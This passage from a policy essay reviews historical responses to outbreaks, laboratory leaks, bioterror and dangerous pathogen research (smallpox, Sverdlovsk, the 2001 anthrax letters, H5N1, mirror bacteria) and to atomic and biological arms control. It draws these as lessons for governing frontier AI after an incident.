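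Soldiers made up much of the help that arrived. Médecins Sans Frontières, an aid organization that normally keeps its distance from armies, had asked governments to send military as well as civilian medical teams. Obama announced up to 3,000 American troops, about 2,800 of whom deployed, and Britain sent about 750 people to Sierra Leone. They built treatment centres, moved supplies and trained health workers.

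Some of this help came too late. The *New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment centres the American military built in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Nobody knew the previous September how quickly the number of cases would fall, so the low figure does not prove the deployment was a mistake. Nearly all the American troops had left by the end of April, which shows that a military role in a health emergency can be temporary.

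### COVID-19 and emergency powers

COVID-19 brought exceptional measures to far more people than Ebola had. The WHO's declaration of an international emergency lasted from January 30, 2020 to May 5, 2023, but the duration of national emergency powers varied widely. In France, where Macron had declared war on the virus, a law of March 23, 2020 created a "state of health emergency" that let the government restrict movement by decree. Parliament had to renew these powers repeatedly, and the last of the special arrangements expired on July 31, 2022.

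Hungary's parliament voted in March 2020 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán govern by decree without a fixed end date. It ended that arrangement in June, but the government declared another emergency in November. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was running out, Orbán declared a new one, citing the war in Ukraine.

The United States used Title 42, an old public health law, to expel migrants at the border without the usual chance to claim asylum. Health officials issued the order in March 2020, and border officials used it for about 2.8 million expulsions. It stayed in force until May 11, 2023, partly because a court blocked an earlier attempt to end it. By 2023, Americans had few other pandemic restrictions left. Together with the Hungarian case, this suggests that emergency powers last longest when officials find another use for them.

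Fear of the virus also sped up technological development. In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine programme run jointly by the health and defence departments, with an initial budget of about $10 billion and an army general in charge of operations. Americans received the first authorized vaccines that December. Health officials had earlier wanted to protect the armed forces, as in Resolution 1308, but now the armed forces were helping to run a major medical programme.

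### How the virus became a reason to fear a rival

In early 2020 many leaders described the virus as a common enemy, which might have encouraged them to cooperate. But Chinese and American officials soon blamed each other for it. On March 12 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, where doctors identified the first cases. Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". On April 30 he said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but he would not describe that evidence.

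The idea of a laboratory accident becomes a rival-as-threat claim when the speaker presents the Chinese government as the continuing danger and asks for measures against it. Trump did this on May 29, when he accused China of controlling the WHO and announced that the United States would end its relationship with the organization. A scientist who believes the same idea might instead ask for stricter rules in every country's laboratories. The quarrel also hurt other states. After Australia's government called for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus, China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of dumping.

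American intelligence agencies could not settle where the virus came from. In an unclassified summary of August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, while one agency favoured a laboratory-related incident with moderate confidence. They agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a research-related origin, also with low confidence. The question stayed open partly because China had not shared all the early data that investigators wanted, and its accusers used this as another argument against it.

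Years earlier, Supari had similarly accused the United States over biological weapons. An AI accident in a foreign laboratory could easily prompt the next such accusation. Outsiders would depend on the host government for records, which it would have reasons to withhold even if it had intended no harm.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A circulating virus has no owner who would want it to keep spreading, although Indonesia did claim a right to its virus samples. Companies can make money from vaccines and treatments, but they don't sell the infection, and an army gains no dependable advantage from a disease that also infects its own troops. Governments paid heavily to control COVID-19, especially when they closed businesses, but they did not have to give up anything they wanted from the virus itself.

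Frontier AI models have owners, paying customers and armed forces that want to use them. A government that restricts these models gives up some of the benefits of using them, and may fear that a rival will not. The expected loss from letting a rival get ahead, earlier written as *q* × *L*, is close to zero when a government tries to eliminate a circulating virus, but with AI it may be large enough to determine whether the government restricts the models.

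During the outbreaks, states competed mainly for defences, such as drugs, vaccines and the samples needed to make them. With AI, the defence may be more AI, as players in the RAND exercise argued. A closer parallel to AI is a dangerous virus in a laboratory, which scientists and governments may want to keep and study even when they agree its escape would be a disaster.

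## How research on dangerous pathogens was restricted and expanded

Scientists keep dangerous viruses and bacteria in laboratories to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, but the work can cause an outbreak if a microbe escapes or someone steals it. Since the late 1970s, governments have reacted to laboratory accidents and attacks by stopping some of this research, moving it to fewer places, hiding it, or paying for much more of it. Their reactions are the closest precedent for how a serious incident might affect AI development.

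### Smallpox and the last two laboratories

On August 11, 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with a headache and muscle pains. Doctors diagnosed smallpox 13 days later, and she died on September 11. The last known natural case had occurred in Somalia the previous October, and the WHO was about to certify the world free of the disease.

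Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, considered five possible sources of Janet Parker's infection. One was virus that had survived in her studio since 1966, when another photographer there caught smallpox. The laboratory seemed the most likely source, but a court dismissed the safety regulator's case against the university, and nobody established how the virus had reached her. Her death still raised the question of whether anyone needed to keep working with smallpox. After a similar escape from a London laboratory killed two people in 1973, the government had responded with better safety rules.

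According to WHO's *Post-Eradication Operations*, 75 laboratories held the smallpox virus in 1975, seven in December 1979, four at the end of 1981 and two from the start of 1984. WHO officials had begun asking laboratories to give up their stocks in 1976, before the Birmingham death. WHO describes that death and the 1980 declaration that smallpox was gone as together providing a strong incentive to finish the process.

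South Africa was one of the last countries to give up its smallpox virus. It was politically isolated, and its health officials worried that they could not diagnose a suspected case without a stock of their own. Keith Dumbell, a British virologist, gave them cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which they could use for diagnosis but could not reproduce on their own. The government destroyed its stocks in December 1983. The remaining virus was at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and in Moscow.

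The WHO restricted research on the smallpox virus through inspections and persuasion, without anyone declaring an emergency. This is a case of risk-based governance, and no later effort to restrict research on a pathogen has been as thorough. Most of the work stopped, and the rest moved to two places. The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) also lists rules that barred laboratories from passing on their fragments of the virus's DNA or inserting them into related viruses.

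The restriction had two large gaps. WHO member states planned to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus in 1999 but postponed this, partly because American officials wanted the virus to develop drugs and vaccines in case of an attack. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet military had kept producing smallpox for weapons during the 1980s. If he was right, the Soviet government, one of the two trusted with the virus, was also hiding a much larger supply.

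### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that is usually fatal when inhaled unless it is treated promptly. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military site in the city.

The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that those officials might have saved more lives if they had known. The story reached the West that autumn despite the KGB's efforts to suppress it. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, intelligence officers then looked again at satellite images from the spring and noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. The suspected accident further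 strained relations between Washington and Moscow, which were already deteriorating.

Outside experts could not settle the matter for years. In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to study the classified evidence. In 1986, the NZ Herald reports, he called the Soviet explanation "plausible". In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that "our military development was the cause", and Meselson travelled to the city with a team to investigate. The resulting study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the compound. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

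Soviet anthrax work continued after it caused an accident that killed dozens of people. Alibek said that the government moved production to a new plant in Kazakhstan and that the programme kept growing, although the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that American scientists suspected Compound 19 itself was still operating when the study came out. Only a small circle of officials knew for certain that the programme existed, so nobody else could demand that it stop.

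Secrecy is easier in a dictatorship, and Soviet officials had an extra reason to lie because their programme was illegal. A legal AI project in a democracy would face more questions, but its managers would also control the records of any accident.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Some of the letters contained the words "Death to America" and praise of Allah, and many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. In his State of the Union address of January 2002, President Bush accused Iraq of plotting to develop anthrax. A year later Colin Powell, his secretary of state, held up a small vial at the UN Security Council while arguing that Iraq was hiding biological weapons.

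According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the FBI alleged in August 2008 that the "sole culprit" was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped to develop an anthrax vaccine for American troops. Ivins had killed himself a few days before the announcement, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters is plausible but unproven, and some scientists still doubt it. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found the genetic evidence consistent with the spores having come from a flask that Ivins controlled, but said that science alone could not prove it. The Government Accountability Office criticized the FBI's genetic testing in 2014. The bureau also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's unusual night hours in the laboratory, but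 several of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. Before accusing Ivins, the government had wrongly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

### New rules for select agents

Congress restricted access to dangerous pathogens before it knew who had sent the letters. A 1996 law already required laboratories to register before sending each other the dangerous microbes and toxins listed as select agents, but they could keep these agents without registering. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for certain people, including some foreigners and people with criminal records, to transport or receive select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required everyone who possessed or used the agents to register.

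The rules that followed required the FBI to check each person who wanted access against criminal, immigration and national security databases. Laboratories had to write security plans, keep records and report any loss or theft, and government inspectors could arrive without notice. A violation could bring a fine of up to $500,000 for an institution, or up to five years in prison. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions for possible penalties, and 13 of them had paid a total of about $2 million.

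Congress passed these laws in the normal way, though it rushed the PATRIOT Act, and a laboratory that met the conditions could continue its work. Most of the new system therefore counts as regulation, despite the FBI's role. The exclusion of some foreigners is closer to security thinking. Like the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, it used nationality as a proxy for danger. It would not have stopped Ivins, an American whose job was to work with anthrax.

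Some research stopped. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than guard it, and scientists later regretted losing strains that might have helped the investigation into the anthrax letters.

### The growth of biodefence

As the rules became stricter, the government also spent far more on the research they covered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) estimated that federal agencies had spent or allocated over $40 billion since the attacks on preventing and defending against biological weapons. The table combines its estimates with figures that GAO collected. Level 3 laboratories are equipped to handle microbes, such as anthrax, that can kill people who inhale them.

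| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding against biological weapons | $1.3 billion (2001) | $7.2 billion (2004) |
| Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $53 million (2001) | $1.8 billion (2004) |
| Level 3 laboratories in state public health systems | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| Level 3 laboratories registered with the CDC for select agents | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
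| People the CDC had approved for access | 8,335 (2004) | 10,365 (2008) |
| CDC inspectors for select agents | 25 (2004) | 28 (2008) |

Federal funding almost quadrupled in the first year, to $5 billion in 2002. Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002) reports that spending on the national stockpile of medicines rose from $50 million a year to $644 million. Fauci's *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002) describes the $1.5 billion increase that the president proposed for Fauci's institute as the largest for any institute in NIH history.

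The laboratory figures need more caution because laboratories did not have to register fully until November 2003. No comparable national figure exists from before the letters, and some of the early growth may come from existing laboratories signing up. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) says that the expansion began in the 1990s and accelerated after 2001. White House science officials disputed that there had been an expansion. But the number of registered laboratories kept rising, reaching 1,495 in 2010, and the figures for state laboratories do include a year before the spending increase.

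Level 4 laboratories, which handle incurable diseases such as Ebola, are easier to count because there are so few. In 2007 GAO said there had been five before the attacks and counted 15 in total, including at least one still being planned. In 2009 it used a stricter count and found seven in operation, with construction plans that would bring the total to 13.

The budget totals also exaggerate the role of fear. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion in civilian biodefence funding from 2001 to 2014, including the amount requested for the last year. Only $13.9 billion of this was for programmes solely for biodefence. The rest also supported hospital preparedness, basic research on infectious diseases and similar work. Health officials had already wanted many of these programmes, and the anthrax letters helped them get the money.

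Supervision did not keep up with the number of laboratories. Registered level 3 laboratories per CDC inspector rose from about 17 in 2004 to about 49 in 2008, while the inspection programme's budget fell. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, efforts to prevent anyone from acquiring or using biological weapons, including the select agent programme, received less than 2% of the funding between 2001 and 2008.

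GAO found that no agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had or needed, and that none was responsible for assessing the threat from insiders. In 2009 it recommended that the president's national security adviser assign one body to evaluate the laboratories. A representative of the national security staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". Officials who expanded biodefence in 2002 could not have known that the FBI would blame a defence scientist for the 2001 anthrax attacks, but officials in 2009 did know and still declined to count the laboratories.

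The rules did slow the research down in one sense. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues found that scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after the laws of 2001 and 2002, but that each paper cost two to five times as much in research funding. The number of papers is a rough measure, and a sudden increase in funding would reduce efficiency even without new rules. Still, the result suggests how strict security and rapid growth can coexist, since the government made each experiment harder but also paid for many more of them.

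### The dispute over bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding showed that it might become able to. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. The team gave the virus three mutations and then passed it from one ferret to another ten times, until it could travel through the air between cages. The virus needed only about five mutations to spread this way. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, got a similar result by putting an altered H5 gene into the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic.

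Such experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The two teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics thought publishing the method would help a terrorist, or that the virus might escape. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work.

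On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop these experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. During that time, officials and scientists could not find a practical way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. Experts at a WHO meeting in February favoured full publication. The American board then reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. One reason was that Fouchier's virus was less deadly than many had feared, since none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died.

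The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. As with Anthropic, officials had found that they could apply an export law to knowledge inside a laboratory. Both papers appeared by the end of June 2012.

The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, arguing that they had explained the benefits of the work and that several governments had improved their rules. During the pause, the United States told its agencies to review risky experiments with 15 pathogens and toxins. The dispute delayed the work for about a year and led to modest regulation, but it did not keep the results secret or permanently stop the experiments.

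The pause also shows how much can depend on a small audience. Thirty-nine people could stop a line of research because they made up most of the scientists doing it. They could also decide when it was safe to resume, which their critics considered the arrangement's main weakness.

### From the funding pause to the order of 2025

In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had not killed its samples properly. In July, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus, although for 30 years the virus was supposed to have existed in only two laboratories. The CDC also admitted that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill. On July 11 the CDC stopped shipping its most dangerous materials while it reviewed its procedures, according to Safety+Health's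 *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

None of these mistakes happened in a gain-of-function experiment. But critics of that research, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, argued that if even the CDC could lose track of anthrax, nobody should create flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. On October 17 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The lapses made an existing argument more persuasive, and people who already had a proposal could use them to promote it.

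The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH soon let roughly half of them continue. It applied only to federally funded research, although the White House asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and the health department introduced a review in which a panel of officials met in private to weigh the risks and benefits of an experiment before the department paid for it. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved flu experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The government had not announced the approvals, so the research resumed with more secrecy than there had been in the original publication dispute.

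The debate resumed, much more angrily, after COVID-19 and the claim that it came from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration published broader rules, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. He also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

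Trump's order combined the two framings. He described the research itself as a danger to American lives, whoever did it, and blamed the previous administration for funding it in China. He also promised to keep the United States ahead in biotechnology. Deciding which experiments the order covered was difficult in practice. In the summer of 2025 the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis that few people had thought of as gain-of-function research. The deadline for a new policy passed in early September 2025 without one. Trump had presented the domestic suspension as temporary, to last until the policy was ready, so the delay extended it.

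Trump's order went further than the 2014 pause, but it still relied mostly on withholding federal money. A company that paid for its own experiments could continue them, though Trump also asked for a plan to deal with research outside federal control.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop research towards creating mirror bacteria before it had produced anything dangerous. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Biologists have made some mirror-image molecules, and a few hoped eventually to build an entire bacterium from such molecules.

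The group warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might be unstoppable. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so those of people, animals and plants might not detect it. Viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least ten years. They asked researchers not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, because these break down slowly in the body and could make useful drugs.

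The claim has most of the features of a macrosecuritizing move. The scientists described a threat to humanity and to much other life, and put it ahead of scientific freedom. But they asked for no emergency powers, and the danger was years away, so their request is closer to precaution. They were credible partly because some of them were giving up their own research. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

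Other scientists objected that the danger was speculative and that fear of it could make people fear harmless chemistry too. The appeal was also voluntary, so it binds only those who agree with it. Nobody can yet say whether it has worked, because nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium when it was made. But it reached researchers before any company, university or army had much to lose by agreeing.

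### Which conditions frontier AI shares

| | Smallpox stocks | Enhanced flu viruses | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to continue | A few laboratories, and secretly the Soviet military | Flu researchers and some health officials | A handful of biologists | Large companies, their customers and armed forces |
| Where governments or funders could intervene | Vials in known laboratories | Research grants | Research grants | Chips, data centres and export law |
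| How clearly people could define it | Very clearly | With repeated disputes | Clearly for whole cells | Poorly, because one model has many uses |

Research was easiest to restrict when few people needed it. By 1980 smallpox no longer infected anyone, and most of the laboratories that held the virus had little use for it. Frontier AI has paying customers and military users, so it would be much harder to restrict.

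Public funding also helped, because the American government could pause flu experiments it was paying for by sending a letter. It doesn't fund private AI companies in the same way, but it can impose export controls, which have affected Anthropic, and restrict the supply of chips. These powers are stronger than a research agency's, but using them costs the economy more, and the companies can afford better lawyers than a university laboratory can.

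AI is easier to control in another respect, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can afford, whereas a small laboratory can grow a virus. If governments wanted to stop the training of larger models, they would have fewer places to inspect than the CDC has laboratories. Controlling existing models is harder, since anyone who obtains the weights can copy them perfectly. Pathogens are becoming easier to copy too. In 2018 Canadian researchers described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post for about $100,000. Someone with the right skills might therefore recreate smallpox without access to the stock in Atlanta or the one now held in a Russian laboratory.

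A substitute can also make restriction acceptable. South Africa gave up its virus after receiving harmless fragments that could be used instead. An AI company might similarly accept a ban on models with dangerous biological knowledge if it could sell one without that knowledge. It could hardly accept a substitute for general ability, because that is what its customers pay for. The suspended tuberculosis projects show that even a narrow ban may stop much harmless work if officials can't define the danger precisely.

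The strongest reason to expect dangerous research to grow after an AI incident is that defence can require working with the means of attack. Making an anthrax vaccine, for example, requires keeping anthrax. After 2001, this gave officials who feared a biological attack a reason to fund more laboratories that worked with the same microbes, and the scientists best placed to advise them stood to receive the money. By contrast, smallpox had an old and effective vaccine, so governments could give up the virus without feeling defenceless. After a cyberattack by an AI system, AI companies and defence agencies could argue, as with anthrax, that defence requires work on similar systems.

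Timing may matter as much as any of these conditions. The appeal against mirror bacteria came before anyone had customers or a budget to protect. It is too late to make such an early appeal against frontier AI as a whole, but perhaps not against particular abilities that no company has yet built or sold.

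## Why claims of a threat to all humanity often lose to national security

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria were trying to protect everyone on Earth. No government acts for humanity, so people who make such claims, unlike a president or defence minister, need a few powerful states to accept the claim and restrain themselves. Those states have often refused when they also feared each other. This matters for AI because the leading developers work in two rival countries.

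### Security on the scale of humanity

Buzan and Wæver set out their theory of macrosecuritization in a 2009 article. Most research on securitization had dealt with states and nations, which have governments to speak for them and loyal citizens. They noticed that some claims about threats are made on a much larger scale and draw smaller ones together. During the Cold War, for example, American leaders presented communism as a threat to the whole free world, and governments from Greece to South Korea described their own enemies as part of it. A shared danger could also push older quarrels aside, as when France and West Germany became allies against the Soviet Union even though French and German armies had fought three wars in seventy years.

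Buzan and Wæver counted the Cold War as macrosecuritization even though it set two halves of the world against each other. Here the word refers only to claims made on behalf of all humanity. A nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI system could kill people on both sides of any border, so the danger could in principle unite rivals the way fear of the Soviet Union united France and West Germany. For that to happen, the rivals have to agree about the danger and trust each other to act on it.

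### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states fail to mobilize against dangers that could destroy them all. He finished it shortly before his death in March 2023, and the online memorial *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reprints his summary. Sears starts from the absence of a world government. Since nobody has both the authority and the means to protect humanity, he argues, the great powers together decide whether it is protected.

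Within each great power, the claim that a technology threatens humanity competes with the claim that a rival threatens the nation. The great powers may agree on joint action if the claim about humanity prevails among them. If the national claim prevails, they put their own power first, and macrosecuritization fails because, as Sears writes, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

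Sears proposed three conditions that decide which account wins: how stable the distribution of power is among states, the interests of the people making each claim and their influence over their government, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. He looked at ten cases, including climate change and the loss of biodiversity, and examined three in depth: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Gideon Futerman, who later applied the theory to AI, counts four of the ten (nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole) as at least partly successful.

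Sears judged macrosecuritization by its results. In his definition, it fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a threat to humanity and offers hope through extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. This test is much harder to pass than the Copenhagen School's, under which securitization succeeds once the audience accepts the claim and would tolerate exceptional measures. If every government accepted a warning and then adopted a weak treaty, the Copenhagen School could count this as a success and Sears as a failure. His test also requires judging how large the danger was and how much action would have been enough, which securitization theory otherwise leaves to experts.

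### The attempt to control atomic energy

Some of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb warned that it threatened all humanity before anyone had used it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race after the war, but they refused. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and that no country could keep its lead for long. These scientists understood the bomb better than almost anyone in government, but secrecy prevented them from addressing the public.

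The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August gave them a large audience. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even for a world government. In September Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, advised President Truman to approach the Soviet government directly, warning that it would otherwise distrust American intentions and hurry to build its own bomb. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution, which created a commission to draft proposals for eliminating atomic weapons.

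An American committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal worked out how international control of atomic energy might work. The advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a country can use the same uranium and many of the same plants for electricity or for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then not have to guess what a government intended, because any national plant of this kind would be a violation. A state that seized the plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, which would give other states some warning.

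The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes his opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." The speech was a nearly complete securitizing move, in which Baruch spoke of everyone's survival and asked states to hand over control of a strategic industry. But he had also added to the advisers' design the demands that violators face certain punishment and that no Security Council member use its veto to protect them.

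The Soviet government objected to losing its veto and to the order of the steps. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and reveal its uranium much earlier. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then settle the details of control. American officials would not give up their bombs in exchange for a promise. On July 1, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

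Both governments had been acting on national security long before that vote. Stalin ordered an urgent programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In February 1946 Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. On August 1 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, an exceptional measure that Congress had accepted to protect an American advantage. The act made almost all knowledge about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and cut off even the British, who had helped to build the bomb.

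These events fit Sears's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that US-Soviet rivalry caused the failure of international control and the language of national security was mostly a symptom of that rivalry. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, traces how states adopted the bomb and came to depend on it. Rendall thinks that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If Stalin would have refused any plan, the way Americans described the danger made little difference. Even if Baruch had kept the veto and offered to destroy the American bombs sooner, Stalin might still have suspected that the United States would hide a few.

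### The ban on biological weapons

Twenty-six years after Baruch's speech, the same two rivals agreed to ban biological weapons. President Nixon had announced in November 1969 that the United States would give them up, whatever other countries did. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with biological and chemical weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. In its preamble, governments declared they were acting "for the sake of all mankind".

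They also had more selfish reasons. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable and thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, and that if the United States developed them further, it would show weaker states how to threaten it. Rivalry alone cannot explain the failure of 1946, because the Cold War was still going on in 1972.

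Sears's three conditions differed between the two cases. The entries in the table are inferences from the history and do not come from his dissertation.

| Condition | Atomic energy, 1945–1946 | Biological weapons, 1968–1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of power | Unsettled after the war, with only one state holding the bomb | Fairly stable, with large nuclear arsenals on both sides |
| Influence at home | Scientists had public support, but the armed forces and much of Congress wanted to keep the secret | Scientists could reach the White House, and few officers depended on the weapons |
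| Leaders' beliefs | Truman had doubts about control, and Stalin wanted a bomb | Nixon saw little use for the weapons, but Soviet leaders privately did |

The Soviet weapons programme behind the Sverdlovsk outbreak violated the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, which supposedly made civilian medicines but secretly developed weapons, and which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some officials involved apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

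The negotiators had made such a deception fairly easy. They included no inspections, and a state that suspected a violation could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. They also left room for defensive research. *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, published by E-International Relations, quotes Article I as covering microbes and toxins held with "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". A government can claim such a justification for small quantities of almost any microbe. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

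Whether the Biological Weapons Convention succeeded depends on the period considered. Sears's case ends in 1972, when governments had just signed it. If the test is whether states neutralized the danger, the secret Soviet programme counts heavily against the treaty. Yet the United States destroyed its biological weapons, and the convention helped make them so disreputable that no government now admits to having any. Macrosecuritization probably had little to do with these results, since nobody suspended a normal rule and legislatures approved the treaty in the usual way. Whatever the treaty achieved came through ordinary diplomacy about weapons that generals did not value much.

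The treaty supports an argument that Lewis-Jones makes about nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones calls protecting humanity from extinction or the collapse of civilization "existential security", and argues that it will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. In principle they should, because a state that takes part in a nuclear war may not survive it. Lewis-Jones cites a series of Taiwan war games in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. But the argument also weakens the contrast Sears drew. If a claim of a threat to humanity usually succeeds when it coincides with national interest, a campaigner may do better to show each government what it stands to lose.

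### How nuclear weapons became hard to give up

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall attributes the survival of nuclear weapons partly to timing. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity's future and whether it called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and defence industries had organized themselves around the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not learn what it will do until too many of them depend on it.

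Florian Rabitz, a political scientist, describes a similar trap in international rules about technology. Uncertainty about a new technology, and states' unequal ability to develop it, make strong agreements nearly impossible at first. Cooperation should become easier as the uncertainty fades, but by then the early, weak rules are entrenched, and states have less reason and less ability to depart from them.

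Rendall's other explanation concerns how often disasters happen. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. The invented figures below show why a politician might accept this trade-off even if more people die in the long run.

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major war in any year | 3% | 0.5% |
| Deaths in such a war | 50 million | 1 billion |
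| Average deaths per year | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| Chance of war in a four-year term | 11% | 2% |
| Chance of war in a century | 95% | 39% |

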